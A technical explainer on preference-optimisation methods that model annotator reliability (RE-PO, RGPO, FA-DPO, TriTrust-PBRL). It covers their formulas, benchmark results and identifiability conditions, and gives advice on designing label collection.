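With cDPO, the push stops once p reaches 0.8 and reverses above that. With rDPO, every push is stronger than in DPO. The errors from wrong labels cancel on average if flips are random and e is correct, but a single wrong label can do a lot of harm when the dataset is small. The mixture gives almost no weight to a label that the model strongly contradicts. This protects the model from misclicks, but it also makes it hard for a correct label to fix a confident mistake.

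### How RE-PO weights a label

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single error rate with a reliability ηk for each annotator k. It treats the correctness of each label as a hidden yes-or-no variable and uses EM to infer it. It uses the likelihood from Crowd-BT, with the language model supplying the scores.

In the E-step, RE-PO calculates the probability that a label is correct:

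w = pηk / (pηk + (1 − p)(1 − ηk)).

Suppose the language model gives the stated winner a probability p of 0.2. If the annotator's reliability ηk is 0.7, the weight w is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or 0.37. If ηk is 0.95, w is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04), or 0.83. The log-odds of w are the log-odds of p plus those of ηk, so at a reliability of 0.8 the two terms would cancel and w would be 0.5.

In the M-step, w stays fixed and the language model takes a training step on the loss

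−[w × log p + (1 − w) × log(1 − p)].

This loss pushes the score gap with strength w − p, which is 0.17 and 0.63 for the two annotators above, compared with 0.80 in plain DPO. Whenever the annotator's reliability is above 0.5, w is larger than p, so even a label with a very low w pushes slightly towards the annotator's choice. A wrong label loses most of its influence, but other labels have to correct the error. Cao and colleagues instead write that a low w flips the direction of training towards the true preference.

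One example comes from a task that asked for a single category number. The dataset's preferred reply gave the right number, then invented and answered several more questions, some of them wrongly. The rejected reply gave the number and a short explanation. RE-PO assigned this label a w of 0.037. If the annotator's reliability was 0.9 at that point, the label had about a thirtieth of the influence it would have in plain DPO.

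The M-step also sets each annotator's reliability to the average w of their labels. Recalculating this over the whole dataset after every training step would be slow, so RE-PO keeps a running estimate:

new ηk = (1 − α) × old ηk + α × (average w of k's labels in the current batch).

In the main experiments, every annotator starts with a reliability of 0.9, and α = 0.1. If an annotator's labels in the next batch have an average w of 0.6, the annotator's reliability falls from 0.90 to 0.87.

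The running estimate is about as noisy as a plain average over the last 19 batches that contained the annotator. This noise is harmless when one annotator supplies every label. With hundreds of annotators, a batch may contain only one label per person, so each estimate rests on roughly that person's last 19 labels. If someone appears in only five batches, the starting value still has 59% of the weight in their final estimate. A developer who wants to report individual reliabilities should recompute them from all the labels after training.

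### What the convergence theorem assumes

Cao and colleagues prove that repeated reliability updates converge to an annotator's true reliability from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfectly calibrated model, whose probabilities match the true preference probabilities. It also requires some of these probabilities to differ from one half, since labels on evenly matched pairs contain no information about reliability. The proof uses the fact that, with the preference probabilities fixed, the likelihood is a strictly concave function of ηk and so has a single peak, which is at the true reliability.

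Calibration is a strong assumption because ordinary training fits the noisy labels. Suppose the true preference probability for some pairs is 0.9 and annotators have a reliability of 0.8. They will choose the better reply 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. If the model learns to predict 74%, a reliability of 1 fits the labels perfectly, and RE-PO's updates will move its reliability estimate towards 1.

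Cao and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that they start from instruction-tuned models that already have sensible preferences. This helps less than it seems to with DPO, because the scores measure how far the model has moved from its reference version. When training starts from that reference, p is 0.5 for every pair and w equals the annotator's reliability. Whatever the model then learns about which replies are better comes from the labels. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned model could assign high confidence to wrong labels. They also tested the estimates by injecting noise, as a later section describes.

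### RE-PO's benchmark results

Cao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's replies to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long replies. They applied RE-PO to DPO and three related methods. IPO pushes the gap between the two replies' scores towards a fixed target, SimPO scores replies by their average log-probability per token, and CPO adds a term that raises the probability of the chosen reply. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate, then the raw win rate, in per cent.

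| Model and method | Standard | Label smoothing | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO | 28.5 / 28.6 | 29.7 / 27.5 | 35.5 / 33.0 |
| Mistral, IPO | 30.8 / 28.0 | 29.7 / 28.7 | 32.9 / 30.5 |
| Mistral, SimPO | 28.3 / 29.7 | 26.5 / 27.1 | 30.4 / 32.9 |
| Mistral, CPO | 26.3 / 26.4 | 28.5 / 28.8 | 27.6 / 27.8 |
| Llama, DPO | 40.8 / 42.9 | 41.3 / 42.6 | 44.1 / 46.2 |
| Llama, IPO | 43.6 / 41.6 | 40.3 / 38.2 | 48.3 / 48.6 |
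| Llama, SimPO | 44.5 / 37.1 | 48.1 / 38.7 | 46.9 / 39.4 |
| Llama, CPO | 35.9 / 40.3 | 35.3 / 34.8 | 40.1 / 43.8 |

RE-PO beat the standard version in all eight rows. Its DPO version also beat rDPO and Hölder-DPO, which is a loss designed to ignore extreme outliers. rDPO reached length-controlled rates of 28.1% on Mistral and 37.3% on Llama, while Hölder-DPO reached 30.1% and 39.3%.

The training sets had no annotator identifiers, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as the work of one virtual annotator, and none of these gains can come from telling annotators apart. RE-PO then reduces to the mixture loss from the start of this section, with the error rate estimated during training. Merging annotators loses information when their reliabilities differ. If half the labels come from annotators with a reliability of 0.95 and half from annotators at 0.65, the virtual annotator has a reliability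 of 0.80. When the model gives the stated winner a probability of 0.2, every label gets a w of 0.50, whereas individual reliabilities would give 0.83 for the first group and 0.32 for the second.

In the IPO rows, RE-PO also changes the form of the loss. RE-PO computes a probability for each label by applying the logistic function to the loss for the opposite label minus the loss for the observed one. For DPO, this gives the Bradley-Terry probability. IPO's loss is (h − 1/(2τ))², where h is the gap between the two replies' log-ratios, so the difference is 2h/τ. The RE-PO version of IPO therefore has a logistic loss with no fixed target, even when every label has a weight of 1. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their construction can change such objectives. Some of the improvement over IPO may therefore come from switching to what is essentially DPO with a different scale.

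The seven-point gain for DPO on Mistral also depends on the starting reliability and α. Changing one while keeping the other at its default gave length-controlled win rates between 30.1% and 33.4%, all above plain DPO's 28.5%, but the average gain was under three points. With α at 0.001 or 0.01, the raw win rate fell slightly below plain DPO's.

MultiPref does identify its 227 annotators, and RE-PO estimated a separate reliability for each. On Mistral, the length-controlled win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% and the raw win rate from 26.4% to 28.8%. On Llama, the length-controlled rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% and the raw rate from 39.3% to 44.4%. The gains were similar with a different AI judge, but overall they were no larger than the gains with one virtual annotator. Without a comparison to RE-PO on MultiPref with a single shared reliability, it is unclear how much of the improvement came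 from knowing who gave each label.

On MultiPref, RE-PO estimated most annotators' reliabilities to be close to 1 and some to be much lower. The low estimates persisted when the starting value varied from 0.80 to 0.99, so RE-PO was not simply returning its starting value. However, a low estimate could mean either that an annotator was careless or that they were careful but had unusual tastes.

### RGPO: inferring answers before training

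When several people have labelled each pair, a developer can infer the answers before training. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* with a method called reliability-guided preference optimisation (RGPO). It fits the Dawid-Skene model with three possible answers (a win for either reply, or a tie). An annotator's reliability score is the average of the three diagonal entries in their confusion matrix. RGPO trains on the most probable answer to each pair and drops pairs where that answer is a tie.

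It then weights the remaining pairs by how far reliable annotators agree. Leaving out tie votes, it adds up the reliability scores on each side and converts them to shares P and 1 − P. The weight is

H = −P × log₂P − (1 − P) × log₂(1 − P),

weight = ½ × (1 + tanh((1 − H) / λ)),

where H is the entropy of the vote and λ is a scaling coefficient. With equal reliabilities and λ = 1, a 5–0 vote has an entropy of 0 and a weight of ½ × (1 + 0.76), or 0.88. A 3–2 vote has shares of 0.6 and 0.4, an entropy of 0.97 and a weight of 0.51.

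RGPO gives every pair a weight of at least 0.5, so a 3–2 vote still has 58% of the influence of a unanimous one. In one MultiPref example, two annotators preferred one list of ways to keep food warm and two preferred the other. RGPO labeled one list as preferred and kept the pair in training.

The shares also use the reliability scores directly instead of their log-odds. In the earlier example, where an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 disagrees with two at 0.6, the log-odds rule gives an 80% probability that the first annotator is right. RGPO's shares are 0.43 and 0.57, which gives a weight of 0.51, as if the evidence were almost evenly balanced. Using the Dawid-Skene model's probability for the answer would avoid this inconsistency.

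### Where RGPO helped

Huang and colleagues added RGPO to DPO, SimPO and IPO, and trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on two datasets. The baselines used unweighted voting. They scored each trained model on the two AlpacaEval win rates and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. RGPO raised 32 of the 36 scores, and 15 of those increases were statistically significant.

All four declines were on Qwen. On MultiPref, the Arena-Hard win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1% with DPO and from 81.3% to 80.9% with IPO. On HelpSteer2, the raw AlpacaEval win rate fell from 40.3% to 39.8% with DPO and from 40.6% to 40.0% with IPO.

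RGPO produced its largest gains with SimPO. It raised Qwen's raw win rate after training on MultiPref from 69.1% to 85.4%. On HelpSteer2, SimPO alone had made both models worse, and RGPO recovered only part of the loss. Llama's Arena-Hard win rate rose from 6.1% to 26.1%, still below the 36.9% it scored before training. Qwen remained below its pre-training results on all three scores.

Ablations with DPO and Llama on MultiPref separate RGPO's two stages:

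| Training method | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 39.51% | 35.55% | 43.70% |
| Agreement weights only | 38.97% | 35.77% | 42.50% |
| Inferred answers only | 40.13% | 37.48% | 45.40% |
| Both stages | 40.74% | 38.30% | 46.60% |
| Plain DPO without low-confidence labels | 38.67% | 36.08% | 45.20% |

Most of the gain came from the inferred answers, and the agreement weights helped little without them. Results at other settings of λ also give reason to doubt that the weights help. At λ = 3, the weights range only from 0.50 to 0.66, so all pairs are treated almost equally, yet both AlpacaEval scores were higher than at λ = 1. The Arena-Hard score was lower, at 45.2%.

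The inferred answers differ from ordinary votes mainly in having more ties. Ties rose from 12.27% of pairs to 29.03% on MultiPref, and from 11.71% to 31.90% on HelpSteer2. RGPO and its baselines discard ties, so the MultiPref training set shrank from 9,177 pairs to 7,424. This reduced both the number of pairs and the training time by 19%.

RGPO may therefore work mainly by removing disputed pairs. The comparison with confidence filtering does not rule this out, since that filter removed only 1,712 of 41,844 individual labels. A better control would drop as many pairs as RGPO does, starting with those whose votes were most evenly split, without estimating annotator reliability.

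When the Dawid-Skene model infers a tie, the two replies may not be equally good. The model sorts pairs into three groups that explain the pattern of votes, but it doesn't require annotators to have chosen "tie" on pairs in the tie group. If their votes on those pairs are mostly split between the two replies, the group consists of pairs they disagree about.

That could explain why reliability scores on MultiPref averaged only 0.646 under RGPO, while RE-PO put most of the same 227 annotators near 1. An annotator who is right on 85% of clear wins for either reply, but labels only 25% of inferred ties as ties, would score 0.65 under RGPO. RE-PO's reliability score has no tie category, and the method can attribute disagreement on close pairs to the small score gap. Because the two scores measure different things, a developer should not apply a cut-off designed for one method to the other.

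Huang and colleagues found that the annotators who scored below 0.4 had mostly given very few labels. RGPO uses plain maximum likelihood, so partial pooling would be a sensible addition.

HelpSteer2 has no annotator identifiers, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the data instead, treating all the labels in a column as one person's. The six columns had reliability scores between 0.479 and 0.699 and differed in their typical ratings. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the positions capture real differences in annotation behaviour. But columns can differ for other reasons, for instance if only some pairs have enough labels to fill the later ones. Because each column may mix labels from many people, its score can't be taken as the reliability of any individual annotator.

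### Modelling the judgement instead of the annotator

RE-PO gives an annotator the same reliability on a pair of one-line answers as on a pair of long technical reports. Xu and colleagues' flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO) uses the same mixture loss but lets the error rate e depend on the pair instead of the annotator. A logistic regression predicts e from the average and absolute difference of the two replies' lengths, of their log-probabilities under the language model, and of their current scores.

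Training first fits this error model, then alternates between updating it and updating the language model. When 20% of the labels in HH Golden, a version of HH-RLHF, were flipped, accuracy at identifying the better reply was 97% to 99% with the initial fitting and 77% to 85% without it. The loss reverses a label when the predicted error rate exceeds 0.5, whereas RE-PO reverses labels only for annotators whose reliability is below 0.5.

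FA-DPO did much better than DPO on artificial errors. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with FA-DPO identified the better reply 78.9% of the time, compared with 65.0% for DPO and 66.6% for the best alternative. Its win rate against the fine-tuned starting model was 68.5%, compared with 56.1% for DPO.

These tests strongly favoured FA-DPO. Xu and colleagues generated the flips with a logistic model that used the same kind of features as FA-DPO, and they flipped only pairs whose predicted error rate was above 0.8, so the errors were concentrated in an identifiable part of the data. They restricted FA-DPO to length features to imitate an imperfect error model, but in their analysis length alone predicted the flips very well.

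With no added label flips, the gains were much smaller. For the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, FA-DPO's accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 70.8% for the best alternative. Its win rate was 66.9%, compared with 67.0% for plain DPO.

The features also don't depend on which reply the annotator chose. FA-DPO can therefore learn that people make more mistakes on long replies, but it cannot represent a habit of choosing the longer reply, which causes errors only when the shorter one is better.

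Its guarantees have a gap similar to the one in RE-PO's. Xu and colleagues prove that the language model learns the right preferences if the error model is accurate, and that the error model converges quickly if the language model's preference probabilities are accurate. Neither result covers a system that has to learn both models from the same noisy labels.

Reliability-aware preference learning also models the judgement, but it starts from what annotators can assess. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* notes that reward models often give too much weight to length or agreement with the user and too little to factual correctness. The paper adjusts the Bradley-Terry model to account for how well an annotator's feedback should match their true preferences, given their knowledge and judgement. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference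 models gave more weight to factuality than existing methods did.

If annotators rarely have time to check citations, a label on two replies that differ mainly in citation accuracy should count for less, even if the annotator is excellent at judging style and all the other annotators agree. The developer needs evidence about which judgements are hard, such as a small set of pairs that specialists have checked.

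### Which method suits which data

| What the developer has | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| One label per pair, no annotator identifiers | Mixture loss with one estimated error rate |
| The same, and errors that clearly follow length or another measured feature | FA-DPO |
| Identifiers, and many labels per person spread over different pairs | RE-PO with one reliability per annotator |
| Identifiers and several labels per pair | Dawid-Skene answers, as in RGPO's first stage, or RE-PO on the raw labels |
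| Several labels per pair, no identifiers | Majority vote, with evenly split pairs dropped |
| Evidence about which judgements annotators find hard | Reliability-aware preference learning |

For data like MultiPref, with both identifiers and repeated labels, the results slightly favour RE-PO. On Llama-3-8B, RE-PO raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by 4.4 points, and RGPO raised it by 2.8. The gains come from separate studies with different baselines, so the difference may not reflect the methods themselves. RGPO has the practical advantage that, before any training, a developer can read the inferred answers and see which pairs it dropped.

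RE-PO slows training by about 11% on average, although SimPO took 32% to 40% longer with it. It is therefore practical to train once with a single reliability shared by all annotators and once with a separate reliability for each. If the individual version does not predict held-out labels better, the simpler model is preferable, but its single error rate cannot be used to judge any particular annotator.

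## What the data must contain for reliability to be recoverable

Collecting more labels does not always show how reliable each annotator is. Sometimes several quite different sets of accuracies fit the data equally well, and would still do so however many more labels of the same kind were collected. A model is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would leave only one possible set of parameters. Identifiability depends on who labels which pairs, so a developer needs to consider it before collecting labels.

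### When several sets of accuracies fit equally well

In the earlier ten-pair example, A and B agreed on eight pairs, and C agreed with each of them on five. EM estimated that A and B were each 88.7% accurate and C was 50% accurate. But the labels fit exactly as well if A is 100% accurate and B is 80% accurate. For the two pairs on which A and B disagreed, either answer is equally likely to be correct if both are 88.7% accurate, but A's answer is certain to be correct if A is always right.

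The agreement formula that spectral methods use shows why we can't use the labels to choose between these solutions. Let θ = 2p − 1, where p is an annotator's accuracy. Doubling two annotators' agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of their θ values. A and B agree on 80% of pairs, so θA × θB = 0.6. C agrees with each of them half the time, so θC = 0. Values of 0.775 for both A and B give a product of 0.6, but so do 1 and 0.6, which correspond to accuracies of 100% and 80%. Three-way voting patterns don't help either. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) shows that when everyone else votes at chance, the probability of every pattern depends on the two informative annotators only through this product.

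A third informative annotator would solve the problem, because three agreement rates are enough to determine three accuracies. Bonald and Combes prove that every annotator's accuracy can be recovered from binary labels if at least three annotators are not at chance and the average accuracy is above 50%. Their model also assumes that any two annotators label some of the same pairs.

Data that barely meet these conditions can still be almost useless. Suppose a perfect annotator labels the same pairs as two colleagues, and we estimate the perfect annotator's accuracy from the three agreement rates. If both colleagues are 80% accurate, 100 pairs give a standard error of about four percentage points. If both are 60% accurate, the same precision takes about 18,000 pairs. This is because the estimate divides by the product of the two colleagues' θ values, which is 0.36 in the first case and 0.04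 in the second. Bonald and Combes prove that no estimation method can avoid a steep increase of this kind in the data required. Their method limits the increase by judging each annotator against the two others whose labels correlate most strongly with each other.

A tie option makes the requirements stricter. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the Dawid-Skene model is identifiable, apart from the names of the answers, when at least three annotators label enough of the same items and their confusion matrices are invertible. A matrix is not invertible if one of its rows is a weighted sum of the others. An annotator's matrix has this problem if they never click "tie" and split their votes evenly on tied pairs, because their row for ties is then the average of their rows for left and right wins. If every annotator does this, the guarantee no longer applies, and the model's estimate of how many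 pairs are ties may be largely meaningless.

### Which annotators need to share pairs

On a large project, two annotators usually have no labeled pairs in common. *Crowdsourcing with Sparsely Interacting Workers* (Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2017) works out how much overlap is necessary when each annotator has the same accuracy on every pair. It uses a graph with a point for each annotator and a line between any two who labeled some of the same pairs. The accuracies are identifiable only if the graph is connected and contains a loop with an odd number of annotators, such as a triangle. Identifying them also requires assuming that annotators are better than chance on balance.

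Without an odd loop, different sets of accuracies can produce the same agreement rates. Suppose A shares pairs with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A, and each of these four partnerships agrees 68% of the time. All four annotators could be 80% accurate, or A and C could be 95% accurate and B and D 70%. More labels in the same arrangement would not distinguish the two cases. Having A and C label some of the same pairs would, because they would agree on 68% of them in the first case and 90.5% in the second.

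A developer could easily create this problem by accident, for example by sending every pair to one crowdworker and one expert to check the crowdworkers. Every loop in the resulting graph alternates between the two groups and so has an even length, which means the labels can't be used to tell whether the experts are better than the crowdworkers. MultiPref avoids this by collecting two labels from each group. Any design with three labels on the same pair produces triangles, which are loops of odd length.

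One triangle is enough in principle, because we can then work out everyone else's accuracy along chains of shared pairs. But an annotator who clicks at random breaks the chain. If D clicks at random and E shares pairs only with D, they will agree half the time whatever E's accuracy is, so we can't estimate it. It is safer to have each annotator share pairs with several others.

*Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion for Crowd-Sourced Aggregation* (2019) extends the result to groups of annotators with no pairs in common, as long as each group contains an odd loop. The developer then has to assume separately that each group is better than chance.

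### The mirror-image solution

The assumption about chance is necessary because reversing every annotator's answers leaves all the agreement rates unchanged. If accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% fit the data, so do 10%, 20% and 40%, with the opposite answer to each question taken as correct. Each θ changes sign, so the product for any two annotators stays the same. Without the assumption, an estimator could therefore mistake good annotators for bad ones and get every preference wrong.

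No number of labels can rule out the mirror-image solution, in which every inferred answer is flipped and every annotator's accuracy p becomes 1 − p, so the developer needs outside knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues note that in the one-coin model it is enough to know that one annotator is right more than half the time. Gold items, whose true answers are already known, can serve the same purpose. With a tie option, there are six ways to match the three inferred groups of pairs to the three answers. The usual remedy is to assume that each annotator's most common label for a given true answer is the correct one.

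In *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) assume that annotators' average accuracy is above 50%. They point out that this is automatically true if we define the true answer as whatever most of the crowd would say. But "accuracy" then means agreement with the crowd, so an annotator who correctly rejects a popular misconception will look unreliable.

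An average accuracy only just above 50% does little to help us tell good annotators from reversed ones, whose labels are usually wrong. Suppose two annotators are right 80% of the time, two are right 20% of the time, and 16 others are right 51% of the time. The average is 50.8%, so the theoretical condition holds. But to tell the two good annotators from the two reversed ones, we would have to detect that the good ones agree with each of the 16 about 50.6% of the time and the reversed ones about 49.4%.

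### Signed trust in TriTrust-PBRL

The mirror image is more dangerous when an agent learns from the result, because an agent trained on a reversed reward learns the opposite behaviour. Hosseini and colleagues study this problem in TriTrust-PBRL, a method for training agents from comparisons of short clips. The method learns a neural reward along with a rationality parameter for each annotator, which they call trust. It can use an annotator's labels when trust is positive, ignore them when trust is near zero, and reverse them when trust is negative.

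An annotator's trust changes according to how their labels compare with the current reward. Suppose clip A scores 2 points above clip B and the annotator's trust is 0.5, so the model gives a 73% chance that they prefer A. Choosing A pushes their trust up with strength (1 − 0.73) × 2, or 0.54, while choosing B pushes it down with strength 0.73 × 2, or 1.46. A random clicker chooses each clip equally often, so their trust falls on average until it reaches zero. Someone who consistently prefers the lower-scored clip ends up with negative trust.

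To keep training stable, TriTrust-PBRL squashes each trust value to between −1 and 1, then divides it by the largest absolute value, so the most influential annotator always has a trust of 1 or −1. It also gives extra weight to labels from annotators whose trust is far from zero. As a result, an annotator's influence on the reward is roughly proportional to the square of their trust, so someone with a trust of 0.1 has about 1/81 of the influence of someone with 0.9, rather than 1/9.

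### The identifiability theorem

Hosseini and colleagues prove that the labels determine the rewards and trust values, up to a change of scale, if two conditions hold:

- The comparisons connect all the clips. If we draw a line between any two clips that an annotator with nonzero trust has compared, we can get from any clip to any other along the lines.
- Shared comparisons connect all the annotators with nonzero trust. Two annotators are directly connected if both have compared the same two clips and those clips have different rewards.

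The proof has to account for the rationality model's undetermined scale, since doubling every gap and halving every trust leaves its predictions unchanged. If two annotators have compared the same clips, the gap must be the same for both, so they share one scale. Links between annotators extend that scale to everyone, and links between clips then let us add up the gaps along any path. Fixing the largest trust at 1 or −1 removes the freedom to rescale. The only remaining freedoms are to add a constant to all the rewards, which is harmless, and to flip the sign of every reward and every trust.

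This theorem assumes that the exact probability of each annotator's choice on each pair is known. That is a stronger assumption than Ma and colleagues make, so the theorem doesn't need an odd loop. If one annotator would choose clip A 88% of the time and another 73%, the log-odds are about 2 and 1, so the first annotator's trust is twice the second's. Estimating those percentages directly would require each person to label the same pair many times. Annotators usually label a pair once, so the method has to estimate each gap using other comparisons.

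Annotators do not always need to have compared the same pairs, however. It can be enough that their pairs share clips, provided the gaps between clips add up. Suppose one annotator's choices show that clip A is 1 point above B and B is 2 points above C. A is then 3 points above C, so a second annotator who has only compared A with C can be placed on the same scale. If they choose A 82% of the time, their trust is half the first annotator's.

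Hosseini and colleagues' own experiments don't satisfy the second condition, because every annotator labels different pairs. The annotators are connected only through the reward function that all their labels train. The researchers acknowledge that their theorem does not cover this case.

### Tests of the reliable-majority condition

The labels can't rule out the mirror image, so the starting point of training has to do so. TriTrust-PBRL starts with a reward of zero for every clip and equal trust in every annotator. The first update is then close to an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, which follows the majority. If reliable annotators outnumber reversed ones, this update moves the reward in the right direction, and the trust updates reinforce it. Hosseini and colleagues call this requirement the reliable-majority condition.

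They tested it on simulated clips with a known true reward. Each of four annotators labelled 256 pairs from a separate set of clips. The table gives the share of 200 runs in which the learned reward correlated above 0.5 with the true reward.

| Annotators | Zero reward at the start | Large random reward at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
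| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

When the method started from zero, the majority decided the direction. With three reliable annotators and one reversed annotator, the average trust was about 0.84 for the reliable annotators and −0.84 for the reversed one. With ten annotators, the method found the right direction in about 99% of runs whenever reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, and about half the time when the two groups were equal. Random annotators had little effect on the direction unless there were many of them and the numbers of reliable and reversed annotators were nearly equal.

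The results for a large random start are harder to explain. Hosseini and colleagues say that such a reward points in an arbitrary direction, which training then locks in. That should give the right answer about half the time. But with three reliable annotators and one random one, it was right in only 18% of runs, and in a separate test with an even larger start, it was never right.

An overshoot seems a more likely cause. When the starting reward is unrelated to the true one, everyone's labels look random, so the updates push every trust value towards zero. Trust starts at 0.01, and dividing by the largest value makes the first update about 100 times larger. By a rough calculation, a typical reward gap of 1.4 produces a first step of about 0.05, which makes everyone's trust negative, so the model learns the opposite of what most annotators prefer. A typical gap of 0.5 produces a step of about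 0.008, which leaves trust positive. This fits the experiments, where the method was still right at least 92% of the time with a gap of 0.5 and a reliable majority. If overshooting is the cause, the failure comes partly from the small initial trust and may not affect other methods the same way. Starting from a zero reward is still a sensible precaution.

Simulated annotators who gave wrong answers were also useful only if they were wrong consistently. When the fourth annotator reversed their answers at random half the time, their estimated trust settled near zero.

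### Results for trained agents

Hosseini and colleagues then trained simulated robots, adding TriTrust-PBRL to PEBBLE, which treats all annotators as equally reliable and collects comparisons while the agent learns. They compared this combination with PEBBLE alone and with RIME and MCP, which are designed to tolerate wrong labels without tracking who gave them. With three reliable annotators and one who always gave the opposite answer, the TriTrust-PBRL agent succeeded about 85% of the time at sweeping an object into a hole. RIME succeeded about half as often, and PEBBLE and MCP had success rates near zero. On a running task, TriTrust-PBRL earned a reward of about 800, while the best alternative earned 570. The advantage was smaller when the fourth annotator answered at random, which is not surprising, since RIME and MCP were not designed for annotators who always give the opposite answer.

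In a walking task with 500 comparisons, labels from two reliable annotators, two random ones and one who reversed the labels led to an average reward of 533. Replacing the reversed annotator with a third random one lowered it to 263. As with log-odds weights, consistent errors carry information that random clicks don't. The same pattern appeared in three of four such tests, each with only five runs per setting.

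The researchers also tried the Crowd-BT formula with the same reward network. It learned more slowly and levelled off at a reward of about 850, compared with 950 for TriTrust-PBRL. This result comes from one task, and it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the formula rather than to the measures that stabilise TriTrust-PBRL.

These experiments used only simulated annotators, each with one fixed level of trust. Negative trust is appropriate only if everyone shares the same goal, since it could otherwise reverse a minority's genuine preferences.

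### How many labels to collect on each pair

All of these methods require a record of which labels came from the same person, so a developer should store a stable identifier for each annotator. Doing this during collection takes almost no effort, and the identifiers are usually impossible to reconstruct later. They also let the developer choose who labels what. Liu and colleagues point out that when annotators differ in rationality, the value of a comparison depends on who answers it as well as on the two items.

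Deciding how many people should label each pair is harder. Karger and colleagues measure the quality of a crowd by q, the average of (2p − 1)² over its annotators. To find the right answer with an error rate of ε, the number of labels needed on each question is proportional to

(1/q) × log(1/ε).

If every annotator is 80% accurate, q is 0.36. If every annotator is 60% accurate, q is 0.04, and each question needs nine times as many labels. Reducing the error rate from 10% to 1% doubles the number of labels needed.

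The formula also shows that a reliability model is most valuable when annotators differ widely in accuracy. A crowd in which 36% of people are always right and the rest click at random has an average accuracy of 68% and a q of 0.36. If everyone were 68% accurate, q would be only 0.13. The mixed crowd therefore needs about a third as many labels, but only if the method can identify the reliable people. Karger and colleagues give an algorithm that does this without knowing anyone's accuracy in advance and needs only a constant factor more labels than the minimum.

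Karger and colleagues prove that adaptive assignment, which chooses questions as answers come in, reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor if each annotator completes one batch and never returns. The reduction may be much larger if the developer can recognise good annotators and hire them again. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, find that adaptive assignment does better than fixed assignment under a more general version of the Dawid-Skene model. When some questions are harder than others, it makes sense to collect extra labels for the ones on which annotators disagree.

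This theory is about getting each answer right. For training a model, spreading the labels over more pairs can be more efficient, as in the earlier comparison with pooled labels. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, study this for image classification. With one label per image, ordinary EM estimates that every annotator is perfect, because the majority vote on each image is just its one label. Their method trains a classifier on the raw labels, estimates each annotator's confusion matrix by comparing their labels with the classifier's predictions, and retrains the classifier using those matrices. They prove that labelling many images once is better than labelling fewer images repeatedly when annotator quality is above a threshold. Their experiments, which included real crowd labels, supported single labels when new images cost almost nothing.

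That approach relies on the classifier fitting correct labels more easily than wrong ones, which is less likely with preferences. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate and its errors are independent of the annotators'. It will agree with a 90% accurate annotator 86% of the time and with a 60% accurate one 59% of the time. With a 70% accurate reward model, those rates fall to 66% and 54%, and distinguishing the two annotators takes more than six times as many labels from each. More labels also don't always improve training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a smaller starting set barely improved the reward model.

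A mixed design avoids most of these problems. Suppose 20 annotators can each label 1,000 pairs. The developer could ask everyone to label the same 100 randomly chosen pairs, then give each person another 900 that no one else labels. This covers 18,100 pairs, compared with about 6,700 if every pair had three labels. If annotators are 80% accurate and make independent mistakes, a majority of the other 19 will be right on nearly all the shared pairs. The developer can then estimate each person's accuracy with a standard error of about four percentage points, almost as good as with known answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* put the cost of a human-labelled pair at $0.10 to $0.70, so the 2,000 shared labels would cost between $200 and $1,400.

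With hundreds of annotators, having everyone label the same pairs wastes effort. The developer can instead divide the shared pairs into sets and assign each set to a new random group of about five annotators. This creates many triangles and gives each annotator a range of partners.

### Judging users who never share a pair

Chatbot companies sometimes show users two replies and ask which is better. Each user asks their own questions, so nobody else labels the same pair, and the company has no known answers to check the labels against. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two replies with models of unequal quality. Attentive users should then choose the better model's reply more often than careless users do.

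Let μ be the probability that a fully attentive user prefers model A's reply, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. Then

P(user chooses A) = ½ + η × (μ − ½).

If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user chooses A 74% of the time and a random clicker 50%. Someone who chooses A 62% of the time, halfway between the two, has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5. The method requires only how often each user chose each model, not the text of the replies.

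Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives η × (2μ − 1), the same form as the agreement formula. Model A's identity acts like a second annotator who always chooses A and is right with probability μ. This leads to the same problem as the ten-pair example. Cai and Li point out that μ = 0.6 with η = 1 and μ = 1 with η = 0.2 both mean the user chooses A 60% of the time. They therefore assume that μ is known and the same for all users, and suggest estimating it from a few tens of expert labels. With 50 such labels and a true μ of 0.74, the standard error is about six percentage points, which can make every user's estimated attentiveness about a quarter too high or too low. But the error affects all users in the same proportion, so it hardly changes their ranking.

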